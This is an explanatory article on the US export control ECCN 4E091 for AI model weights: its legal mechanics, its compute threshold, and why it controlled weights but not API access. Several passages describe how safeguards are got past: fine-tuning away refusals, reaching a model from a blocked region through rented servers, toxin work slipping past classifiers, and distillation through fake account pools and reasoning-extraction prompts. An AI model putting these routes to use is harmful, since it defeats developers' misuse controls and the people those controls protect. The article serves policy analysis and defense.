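# ECCN 4E091: the January 2025 US export control on AI model weights and its rescission

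## What an export classification is, and what the January 2025 rule added

Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 was an entry on the list of goods, software and technology that can need a US government license for export. It covered model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine its outputs. It applied only to the most heavily trained models whose developers had kept the weights private. It was the first entry to cover model weights by name. The US Commerce Department created it in January 2025 as part of a larger rule on AI and advanced chips. In May 2025 the department announced that it would not enforce that rule, and in November 2026 it removed the entry.

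### The statute, the regulations and the list

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which became law on 13 August 2018 as part of that year's defense authorization bill, lets the executive branch list controlled items, forbid their unauthorized export and issue licenses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs these controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are parts 730 to 774 of title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The EAR deal mainly with "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Most weapons fall under separate State Department rules.

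ECRA directs BIS to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, and to keep the United States ahead in science, engineering and manufacturing, two aims that can conflict. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and hear comments before putting it into force. BIS used this exemption both to create 4E091 and to remove it, each time through an "interim final rule", which takes legal effect before the agency collects comments.

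The question of jurisdiction, whether an item is "subject to the EAR", comes before the question of whether it is on the list. Broadly, the term covers everything located in the United States, US-origin items anywhere in the world, and foreign-made items with more than a set share of controlled US content. It also covers some items made entirely abroad with US technology or equipment, under a "foreign direct product rule". It excludes "published" information, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on further sharing. Long-standing BIS guidance also excludes merely renting out computing power. The law firm WilmerHale quotes that guidance in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), which explains that the provider ships no commodity, software or technology to the customer, so there is nothing to control. WilmerHale reads the rule of November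 2026 as a significant exception to this for advanced chips.

An item can be subject to the EAR and still need no license. Most ordinary commercial goods have no specific BIS entry, so they carry the catch-all label EAR99 and can be exported to most buyers in most countries without a license.

### Reading the code

Items that BIS lists have a five-character ECCN. The first character gives one of ten broad categories, and category 4 is computers. The second is a letter for the type of item: A for equipment, B for testing and production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology, which here means information needed to develop, produce or use something. For example, 4A090 covers computers with advanced AI chips, 4D090 covers software for them, and 4E001 covers, among other things, the know-how for building them.

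The first digit after the letter marks the type of control, and 0 is the series for national security. However, BIS's official reasons for controlling 4E091 were regional stability and anti-terrorism. The remaining digits, 91, are a serial number.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the January 2025 rule, describes AI models as software programs, but BIS classified their weights under E, the letter for technology, rather than D, the letter for software. The choice matters in practice because, under the EAR, showing technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export, while giving the same person a compiled program does not.

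### Four ways to move a file of weights

An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States, as when a developer in San Francisco copies a file of weights covered by the entry to a customer's server in Dublin. A *reexport* is a movement from one foreign country to another, as when the customer sends the file on to Singapore. US law still applies to the reexport even though no American takes part. An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country, as when the customer gives a copy to another company in Dublin.

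A *deemed export* happens without anything crossing a border. If the developer lets an engineer who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence read the file in California, the EAR treat this as an export to India. Applying this rule strictly would have caused difficulties for AI laboratories, which hire from many countries, so BIS waived the new weights requirement for deemed exports to permanent, regular employees of companies based in the United States or in the allied countries that the rule named.

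### What decides whether a license is needed

Once an item is classified, the exporter looks up the *reason for control*. Most reasons work through the Commerce Country Chart, a table with a row for each country and columns for the reasons. A mark where row and column meet means the export needs a license. The anti-terrorism control on 4E091 worked this way and applied to a few countries, such as Iran, Syria and North Korea. For the regional stability control, BIS instead wrote the requirement directly into section 742.6 of the EAR and applied it to every destination.

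Whether an export needs a license can depend on its *destination*, and the countries affected can differ between similar products. The January 2025 rule split advanced chips into two grades. The stronger grade, 3A090.a, needed a license for export to any country. The weaker grade, 3A090.b, needed a license on regional stability grounds only for certain groups of countries that BIS regards as a concern, so a shipment to Germany did not need a license on those grounds.

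License requirements also depend on the *end user*. BIS keeps an Entity List of companies and organizations that need a license for items that others can receive without one, and it has further rules for military and weapons uses. A parent company's location can matter too. Under the October 2023 chip controls, a data center company in an otherwise unrestricted location still needed a license if its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. An exporter who checks only the destination country can therefore wrongly conclude that no license is needed.

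A *license exception*, found in part 740 of the EAR, is a standing permission to make an export that would otherwise need a license. An exporter who meets its conditions can export without applying for one. BIS made only one exception available for 4E091, the new License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). It expressly ruled out Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that covers many sensitive exports to close allies.

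If no license exception applies, the exporter applies for a license, and BIS decides with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy under a published review policy. A "presumption of approval" or "presumption of denial" is the starting point of that review, and an applicant can in principle overcome a presumption of denial.

The file in San Francisco is subject to the EAR because it is in the United States. It is classified as 4E091, so sending it to Dublin, or anywhere else, requires a license. If the recipient is an Irish company with an Irish parent and good enough security, License Exception AIA removes the need to apply. If the recipient is the Irish subsidiary of a Brazilian group, its ownership rules out the exception, and the license application faces a presumption of denial.

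### Model weights as the rule defines them

BIS took its general description of model weights from an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in 2023, which describes them as numerical parameters within an AI model that help determine its outputs in response to inputs. The entry itself uses the word "parameters" and defines it more broadly as "any value learned during training". This includes weights in the narrow sense and also biases, the constants that a network adds to its sums.

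The surrounding explanation fairly describes how such models work. A developer first designs an architecture, which is an arrangement of mathematical operations, and writes it in code. The untrained model's output is meaningless. Training then feeds large amounts of data through the model while an optimization algorithm adjusts the parameters, so that the results of some operations count for more and others for less. The result is a very long list of numbers.

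BIS includes a small example that shows where the numbers come from. Take a single layer that connects I inputs to O outputs, every input to every output, with no biases. It has

N = I × O

learned parameters, one for each connection. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that makes a million numbers in one layer. A large model has many layers, most of them bigger than this, but the result is still a file that ordinary computers can store and copy. BIS's case for a worldwide control rested largely on that fact, and on the expense of producing the numbers in the first place.

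4E091 did not cover a model's architecture or supporting code. BIS reasoned that these are often already public or can be reverse engineered, and that they are of little use to a hostile user without the trained weights.

### The January 2025 rule in outline

BIS had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and widened the restrictions in 2023 and 2024, out of concern that even small numbers of chips might reach foreign militaries. In January 2025 it turned to large quantities of chips, including those going to countries that were not adversaries. Its theory was that a large enough cluster anywhere could be used to train a frontier model, or that the chips could leak to someone who would train one.

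The larger part of the rule was a worldwide license requirement for chips in entry 3A090.a, computers containing them (4A090.a), and related items. A chip fell into 3A090.a if it scored 4,800 or more on "total processing performance", BIS's measure of raw computing power. A score of 1,600 was enough if the chip also had high computing power for its area. Exceptions, national quotas and a program of pre-approved data centers let much of the trade continue.

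The rule also added an entry for model weights, ECCN 4E091. It applied to models trained with 10^26 or more computing operations, unless the weights were published or the model was weaker than the best published one. A new foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights trained abroad on chips subject to the EAR, so a model that a laboratory in London or Abu Dhabi trained on such chips could fall under US jurisdiction.

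For both parts, the treatment of an export depended heavily on which of three groups a country fell into.

The most favored group, the listed destinations, consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners. Ten were members of the European Union (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden). The others were Canada, the United Kingdom, Norway, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. BIS said it chose places whose governments had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and whose firms would use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests.

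Country Group D:5, at the other end, consisted of the countries under a US arms embargo. The law firm Thompson Hine (2025), in a summary of the rule for clients, listed 23: Russia and Belarus; China, North Korea, Burma, Cambodia and Afghanistan; Iran, Iraq, Syria and Lebanon; Cuba, Venezuela, Nicaragua and Haiti; and eight African countries (Libya, Sudan, South Sudan, Eritrea, Somalia, Zimbabwe, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo). The rule treated Macau the same way.

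All other countries fell in between, including India, Brazil, Singapore, Israel, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. So did 17 of the 27 members of the European Union, among them Poland and Portugal, although both are NATO allies. This middle group could get chips through the quotas and data center approvals. It had much less access to weights, because a company headquartered there could not use License Exception AIA and faced a presumption of denial.

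### Dates

The rule came out a week before the Trump administration took office. On the day it was announced, FedScoop, a news outlet covering government technology, reported in *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* that Jason Oxman, head of the Information Technology Industry Council, had called on the incoming administration to withdraw it. In the same report, Nvidia's Ned Finkle complained that the rule covered technology already present in gaming PCs. Neither objection, as quoted there, was about model weights.

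The rule took legal effect immediately, but BIS gave companies 120 days from publication before they had to comply with most of it. Two days before that period ended, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), BIS announced that it was suspending enforcement and rescinding the rule, but the formal rescission had to wait for a second rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists 4E091, its foreign direct product rule and License Exception AIA among the provisions this second rule removed. 4E091 was therefore in the regulations for about 22 months.

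| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | BIS announces the rule, effective the same day |
| 15 January 2025 | The rule appears in the Federal Register |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it will not enforce the rule |
| 15 May 2025 | Compliance date for most of the rule, including 4E091 |
| 19 November 2026 | A new BIS rule takes effect and removes 4E091 |

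## Why the rule controlled weights and left API access free

BIS explained 4E091 in the preamble to the January 2025 rule. It argued that the most heavily trained models will help people attack the United States, and that the weights are the part of such a model an adversary cannot rebuild. It also argued that anyone who holds the weights can strip out the safeguards, and that nobody can recall a leaked copy. BIS therefore concluded that it should control the weights wherever they went and leave people free to use the models remotely.

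### The argument in the preamble

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relied on other agencies for its account of the danger. It cited a February 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, that AI could support powerful cyberattacks and mass surveillance and make it easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction. BIS's own example was a model trained on chemical or biological data that gives a novice a protocol and then helps troubleshoot it. BIS accepted that controlling models below the threshold of 10^26 training operations would be ineffective, because their weights were already stored on servers around the world and foreign suppliers offered similar models. In January 2025 it was concerned about the next generation of models, which government technical experts predicted would significantly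 lower the barriers to such misuse.

The case for controlling weights in particular was that producing them takes so much computing. BIS wrote that a developer can produce the weights of an advanced model only by training it on thousands of advanced chips for several months or more. A hostile government with only the architecture and the code could not train its own weights without those chips. The weights control therefore depended on the chip controls in the same rule. If an adversary could buy enough chips, or find a way to need fewer of them, keeping the weights from it would achieve much less.

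Developers add safeguards to the products they run so that a chatbot refuses to help with, say, making a nerve agent. BIS wrote that these safeguards are easier to remove for someone who has the weights. That person can run the model on private machines and train it further until it stops refusing. The weights file also does not include any filters the developer uses to screen requests and answers.

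BIS then argued that a single security failure would be enough to lose control of a model's weights, because they are easy to copy and a thief could instantly send them anywhere. It wrote that a terrorist organization that obtained an advanced model's weights could gain permanent access to all the model's capabilities. The point about copying is hard to dispute, but the example leaves out the hardware the group would need to run a very large model, so it fits a state better than a small cell.

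### Where the rule drew the line

An application programming interface (API) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers and receive answers. A customer in Dublin who receives a copy of the weights can keep the model after a dispute with the developer, whereas the developer can at any time cut off a customer who has only API access. Under 4E091, sending the weights to the Dublin customer was an export. BIS said the rule placed "no new restrictions" on applications and APIs. Older prohibitions, such as those on particular end users, still applied.

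BIS has long taken a similar position on rented computing power, under which the provider ships nothing to the customer. It did see a risk in rentals that would end with a transfer of the model weights. It therefore added a warning sign, "red flag 28", to its compliance guidance for cloud companies that help train a 4E091 model for a customer with headquarters or an ultimate parent outside the listed destinations. The provider should ask whether the customer intends to export the weights. If so, it should apply for any license needed or tell the customer to do so, because it could otherwise be aiding a violation.

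BIS left API access open for several reasons. It thought foreign companies might find uses for advanced AI that American ones would miss, and ECRA directs it to aim controls at technologies that pose a serious security threat. It also thought US developers needed foreign customers to stay ahead, and might have to store models abroad to serve them well. Storing a model abroad would be an export of its weights, so the rule attached security conditions to storage in other countries. BIS also wanted to keep the weights in few places while people everywhere used the models, so that the government and developers could study each generation and work out protections before its weights spread.

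### Thieves do not apply for licenses

A license requirement cannot stop an intelligence service from breaking into a laboratory's servers, but it can limit how many copies of a model's weights exist abroad and who looks after them. BIS made a similar argument, that sending an advanced model to any foreign destination raises the risk of theft, even when the recipient is a trusted company in an allied country with good export controls.

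That is a fair answer for copies held abroad, but it does not address the originals. 4E091 set no security standard for weights that stayed on a server in California, and BIS's assessment was that developers of the most advanced closed-weight models were holding them closely. Much of what a thief would want was therefore probably stored where the entry did not apply.

It is hard to establish from public sources how often anyone steals model weights or tries to. When BIS made this argument, the diversion it cited involved chips that Chinese companies had bought through subsidiaries in countries outside the controls. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two more recent intrusions at Fireworks, a Californian company that sells AI infrastructure to more than 10,000 customers. In the first, a criminal group took billing information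 and credentials for logging in to other systems. In the second, attackers got in through a cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines and took "datasets and other AI-related data". Greig does not list model weights among the losses.

One breach of this kind cannot show whether weights are safe or leaking. A company whose weights were stolen would have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and it might never find out if the intruder only copied files. BIS's premise that a theft would be very harmful therefore rests on reasoning about what weights are, with little public evidence on how likely a theft is.

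### What access alone can hand over

The distinction also assumed that using a model remotely is much less dangerous than having its weights. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers abuse of Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, including break-ins by spies and extortionists who used the model over the internet, as any customer would.

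Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* describes two military cases from the same report. One user, whom Anthropic associated with a Chinese defense manufacturer, had Claude draft a specification for an anti-torpedo fire-control system and help with a technical proposal of more than 200 pages. Another used it to write roughly 16 software modules for electronic warfare and for attacking air defenses, and at one point the default scenario contained 12 targets in Taiwan. Neither user had the weights, so a license requirement for weights would not have affected them.

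A biology case from Anthropic, however, largely supports BIS's argument about safeguards, although the company itself judged how well they worked. In May 2026 Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who was studying how bird flu viruses adapt to mammals and had reached Claude from an unsupported region through rented US servers. Anthropic's classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous content, block this kind of work on its stronger models, so all of the exchanges took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from its weakest class. Anthropic judged the help to be mainly clerical. Someone with the weights of a stronger model would have had no such filter to get past.

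The filters were less effective in two other cases, in which researchers used Claude to redesign venoms and toxins. Anthropic had built them to keep known biological weapons away from novices, and work on new compounds mostly went through. The company concluded that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to limit them to users it has vetted, which is hard to reconcile with open API access.

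### Distillation

An adversary may also be able to get much of a model's ability without stealing anything that 4E091 covered, by using distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Laboratories routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own products, but using it secretly on a competitor's model, against its terms of service, is disputed. Distillation matters to BIS's argument if it lets a rival get by with far less than thousands of chips and months of training.

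OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of this in January 2025, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. Detailed numbers followed in 2026, mostly from Anthropic, which counts a request and Claude's reply as one "exchange". Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, reported a total of over 16 million exchanges by three laboratories through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic wrote to two US senators about Alibaba, as eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reported. The September figures come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), and the table includes four of the seven laboratories Anthropic named that month.

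| Disclosed | Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million | not given |
| February 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | not given |
| February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 | not given |
| June 2026 | Alibaba | over 28.8 million | 22 April to 5 June 2026 |
| September 2026 | Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
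| September 2026 | DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| September 2026 | Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | June to July 2026 |

The two Alibaba rows overlap, so they should not be added together. They also use different account counts, almost 25,000 in the June letter and just over 3,500 in September. The September accounts all used the same fixed prompt, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), so the later figure may cover a narrower group.

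Alibaba's operators added an instruction to every request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering, Infobae reports, and Alibaba used the results to train its Qwen models. Moonshot passed about 300,000 of its own customers' queries to Claude over ten days and presented Claude's answers as those of its Kimi model. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, according to Anthropic.

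These counts come from one company, which has publicly supported export controls, and reflect what it believes its rivals did. It says it traced the February campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. The US government has since backed the general accusation. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI name six firms and accuse them of taking billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from American models since at least late 2024.

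The advisory, though, lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1 came out. China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro, citing Reuters. It seems safe to accept that distillation happened on a very large scale, but the exact totals and some of the attributions are less certain.

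These numbers don't measure how much ability moved from one model to another. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that distillation gives Chinese companies "significantly shorter" development times and lower training costs, but they don't say how much shorter or lower. Anthropic argues that distilling at this scale takes advanced chips, which strengthens the case for chip controls. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible, since a laboratory still has to train its own model on the answers it collects. Distillation probably weakens BIS's premise without making it false. A rival still needs a lot of computing power, though less than the preamble assumed, and the model it trains imitates the original but isn't a copy of it.

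### How far monitoring and bans go

The main defense of BIS's decision to control weights but not API access is that a developer can monitor its API users and cut them off, which it cannot do to someone who has the weights. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs of distillation, such as accounts that run around the clock and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost at once. US agencies also recommend measures such as giving suspected distillers slightly altered answers or sending their requests to a weaker model without telling them.

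Bans have worked less well. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories buy it from resellers that run large pools of fake accounts. When Anthropic closes one account, another replaces it, and one network ran more than 20,000 at once. DeepSeek's count rose from 150,000 exchanges in the February disclosure to over 12 million in two weeks of July. Better detection may explain some of the rise, but it seems unlikely that bans were bringing the campaign under control.

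Distillers get some of their data without using their own accounts. Resellers often save their customers' conversations with American models and sell the logs. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes this trade as the part of distillation that is hard to stop. Sold logs are as hard to recall as stolen weights, although they contain far less information.

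Stronger defenses on particular models seem to have done more. Zhipu first targeted the cyber capabilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model according to Infobae, then found it too well defended and switched to the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it saw no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, which are not open to the public. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that Moonshot took significant amounts of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3, but Anthropic's report mentions only one distillation case that involved Fable or a Mythos-class model.

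All of these defenses were voluntary. The January 2025 rule did not require developers to check who was using their APIs, and Anthropic's refusal to sell Claude in China was company policy. The government first restricted access to particular models in June 2026, when it issued orders covering Mythos and Fable.

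## The threshold of 10^26 training operations

4E091 applied to closed-weight models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations, and did not name any specific models. A laptop doing a trillion operations a second would need about three million years to perform that many. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the number in the heading of the entry, in supplement no. 1 to part 774 of the EAR, and explained how to count operations in technical notes below it.

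BIS described the threshold inconsistently in the preamble. In several places it wrote that the control covered models trained on "more than" 10^26 operations, and in another "10^26 or more". The entry used "10^26 or more". Because the entry was the law and the preamble only explained it, a model trained on exactly 10^26 operations would have met the threshold.

### What BIS counted

The control applied to the model's "parameters", or learned values. "Operations" meant the mathematical operations performed in pre-training, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text, and in any later training. BIS's example of later training was fine-tuning, which uses a smaller and more selective set of data. Computing used to collect and curate the data did not count.

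The developer had to include every step of training, "regardless of the implementation and hardware limitations". The total for a training run therefore does not depend on the speed of the chips, and time they spend waiting for data adds nothing to it.

BIS worked through the count for the single layer described earlier, with N = I × O parameters. To produce an output, the layer does N multiplications, each followed by an addition, which makes 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes twice as many, or 4N. Each training example therefore costs 6N operations, and a data set of D examples costs

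operations = 6 × N × D

The layer with a million parameters needs six million operations for every example it sees.

The same formula approximates the training operations for a whole language model if D is the number of tokens in the training text. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps a database of AI models, gives the same figure. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations with a model of that size.

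Outsiders rarely know N and D for a closed model, so they usually work from the hardware. The total is the number of chips, times the speed of each, times the share of that speed that goes into useful arithmetic (the "utilization"), times the length of the run. Take 30,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilization:

30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 = 1.2 × 10^19 operations a second

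10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

The chip speed is realistic, since Epoch AI uses 9.89 × 10^14 for Nvidia's H800 in its estimates. The utilization is somewhat generous, because Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training, which would stretch the same run to between 110 and 257 days. The run requires the same number of operations in every case, but an outside estimator has to guess the utilization, and that guess alone can change the estimate by more than a factor of two.

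### A model that crosses the line late

BIS wrote that developers fix a "compute budget" before training starts, which suggests they would know early whether a model would exceed the threshold. This is a fair description of pre-training but fits current post-training less well.

Suppose the developer in San Francisco pre-trains a model on the same 30,000 chips for 80 days. The total is 8.3 × 10^25 operations, so 4E091 does not apply, and the developer can send the weights to its customer in Dublin without a license under this entry. It then starts reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The chips do less useful arithmetic in this phase, partly because the model generates its attempts one token at a time. Epoch AI assumes a utilization of 5% to 20%. At 10%, the cluster performs 3 × 10^18 operations a second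 and takes 66 days to complete the 1.7 × 10^25 operations left before the threshold. It takes 33 days at 20% and 132 days at 5%.

After that, the weights were a 4E091 item. The copy already in Dublin was still outside the entry because its training total was below the threshold, but the developer could not send an update without a license or a license exception. The entry applied whether the extra training had made the model much better at programming or had changed very little.

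A late crossing like this used to be unlikely because developers used so little computing in the later phases. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that Elon Musk's company xAI said it used ten times as much computing on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

The notes do not mention reinforcement learning by name. Most of its computing goes into producing the model's own attempts, and a developer could argue that this is data collection, which BIS left out of the count. The attempts probably do count, as a step in "subsequent training". BIS also had a separate provision for data that a model generates, which would bring much of this computing into the count even if the developer's argument held.

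### Text written by another model

A developer could try to stay under the threshold by training a smaller model on a large model's output. BIS addressed this in the third technical note, which applied when more than 10% of a model's training operations were performed on unpublished data generated by a single other model. The developer then had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the generating model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations used to train that model.

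For example, a laboratory trains a private "teacher" model with 8 × 10^25 operations and then a smaller "student" with 3 × 10^25. Both are below the threshold. If 20% of the student's training operations are spent on text generated by the teacher, the student's total becomes 1.1 × 10^26, before adding the operations used to generate the text, and the student requires a license although the teacher does not. If the share is 9%, the student's total stays at 3 × 10^25.

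BIS added rules to keep the totals from growing too large. Different checkpoints and fine-tuned versions of a model counted as one model. If several closed models had supplied the data, the developer added only the training operations of the model that had used the most, and no operation could be counted twice.

As written, the rule also covered distillation of a competitor's model, provided the weights fell under US jurisdiction. A company that relied heavily on Claude's answers for training would have had to count the operations Anthropic used to train Claude toward its own model's total. Anthropic does not publish that number, so the company could not have calculated the total.

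### Where the number came from

BIS based the threshold on operations because it considered them a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It relied on research that found performance depended largely on the number of parameters and the amounts of training data and computing. Researchers disagreed about whether parameters or data mattered more, but BIS reported a general consensus that, for a fixed architecture, more computing goes with better performance. It set the threshold at the next generation of models because smaller ones had spread abroad. It also wrote that it would consider better measures if they appeared.

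The phrase "for a fixed architecture" matters because developers constantly change their architectures and training methods. Elsewhere in the preamble, BIS explained that closed-weight developers had made private "algorithmic advances" that gave them more capability from the same amount of computing. BIS therefore knew that the capability corresponding to 10^26 operations would change over time.

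The same threshold had appeared in Executive Order 14110, the 2023 order from which BIS took its description of model weights. That order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. BIS did not cite the order as the source of its threshold, but the match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, five days after 4E091 appeared in the Federal Register.

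Other lawmakers have also drawn lines in operations, most of them at 10^26.

| Measure | Line | Main consequence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | more than 10^26, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | reports to the US government | revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | more than 10^25 | presumption that the model has high-impact capabilities, with extra safety duties | duties apply since August 2025 |
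| 4E091 | 10^26 or more | export license | removed November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | more than 10^26 | published safety information and incident reports | in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | published safety information and incident reports | takes effect January 2027 |

California's definition includes reinforcement learning, which avoids the argument about the notes to 4E091. The European threshold is ten times lower and covers many more models. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25, only two of them above 10^26. A developer in Europe can also contest the presumption. Of all these measures, only 4E091 could stop a developer from delivering a model to a customer because of the number of operations used to train it.

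### Which models have passed it

Probably no released model had crossed the threshold when BIS published the rule. The first to do so in Epoch AI's data was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Given how long such runs take, much of Grok-3's training had probably happened by the time BIS announced 4E091 in January.

The estimates below are Epoch AI's, except that the Grok 4 figure comes from a later summary of its data.

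| Model | Developer | Estimated operations | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | about 5 × 10^26 | based on vague company statements |
| Grok-3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | high precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | speculative |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | low precision |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 3.8 × 10^25 | low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | high precision |

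In its model database, Epoch AI uses the label "speculative" for figures that may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. It thinks Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, a range that includes the threshold. Epoch AI also describes "significant uncertainty" in the Grok 4 figure, but that estimate is five times the threshold, so the true figure is less likely to be below it.

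There seem to be no published estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. According to Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra that month without disclosing its size. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026). At the speed and utilization used above, 100,000 chips would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days, and Nvidia's newer chips are faster. Astra therefore very likely exceeded the threshold, but nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

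A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. The computing used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI (2026). Epoch AI projected from earlier trends that about 30 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. BIS partly addressed this with a second test that could raise the threshold as published models improved.

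### How well operations predict ability

The best support for BIS's proxy is a by-product of how Epoch AI fills gaps in its data. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI estimates the model's training operations from its benchmark scores. It does this by fitting a curve for each benchmark that relates scores to training operations, using models whose training operations are known.

To check the method, Epoch AI hid the true figure for one known model (or one family of models) at a time and predicted it from the rest. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. For Llama 3.1 405B, the method gave 2.6 × 10^25 operations, against a true figure of 3.8 × 10^25. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, it gave 4.6 times the true figure. Scores are therefore related to operations closely enough to tell a small model from a very large one, but too loosely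 to separate a model at 8 × 10^25 from one at 1.2 × 10^26, which 4E091 treated differently.

Epoch AI limited its known models to those that used computing at least as efficiently as the Llama 3 family, since older models got less out of each operation. It also left out "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores might relate differently to training operations. Nearly all the strongest models are now reasoning models. Many estimates of training operations for closed models are based on test scores, so they can't be used to show that operations predict test scores.

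GPT-5 is the clearest case against the proxy. OpenAI's earlier models had each used roughly 100 times as much computing as the one before, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pre-training alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and still beat it on many useful tasks such as coding and search. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) discusses the reasons.

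Until around September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much computing in pre-training as in everything after it. The new reasoning techniques then made the later phase much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would once have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million afterwards could get the same performance with $20 million and $2 million. If the same ratio holds for operations, a laboratory could match a model trained with just over 10^26 operations using about 1.1 × 10^25, roughly a ninth as many. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough figure from limited data and varies by benchmark. Even a fivefold saving would leave the smaller training run far below the 4E091 threshold.

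GPT-5 itself may not have been under the threshold. If GPT-4.5 took 6.4 × 10^25 operations to train, as Epoch AI lists, and GPT-5 took fewer, then 4E091 would not have covered GPT-5, which OpenAI made its flagship model in August 2025. But in its GPT-5 article, Epoch AI guesses that training GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than training Grok 4, which would fit a GPT-4.5 total well above 10^26. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, and only OpenAI could settle the question.

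The newsletter SemiAnalysis makes the stronger claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months the company's progress came entirely from training after the first phase. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a much cheaper model.

A model's performance also depends on computing done after training. A reasoning model does better if it has longer to think, and users can often choose how long. On Artificial Analysis's index, a combined score across several kinds of work, GPT-6 Astra gets 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest, although the training count is the same. Someone who had stolen the weights could use the highest setting if they had enough chips to run it.

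### Skill at hacking

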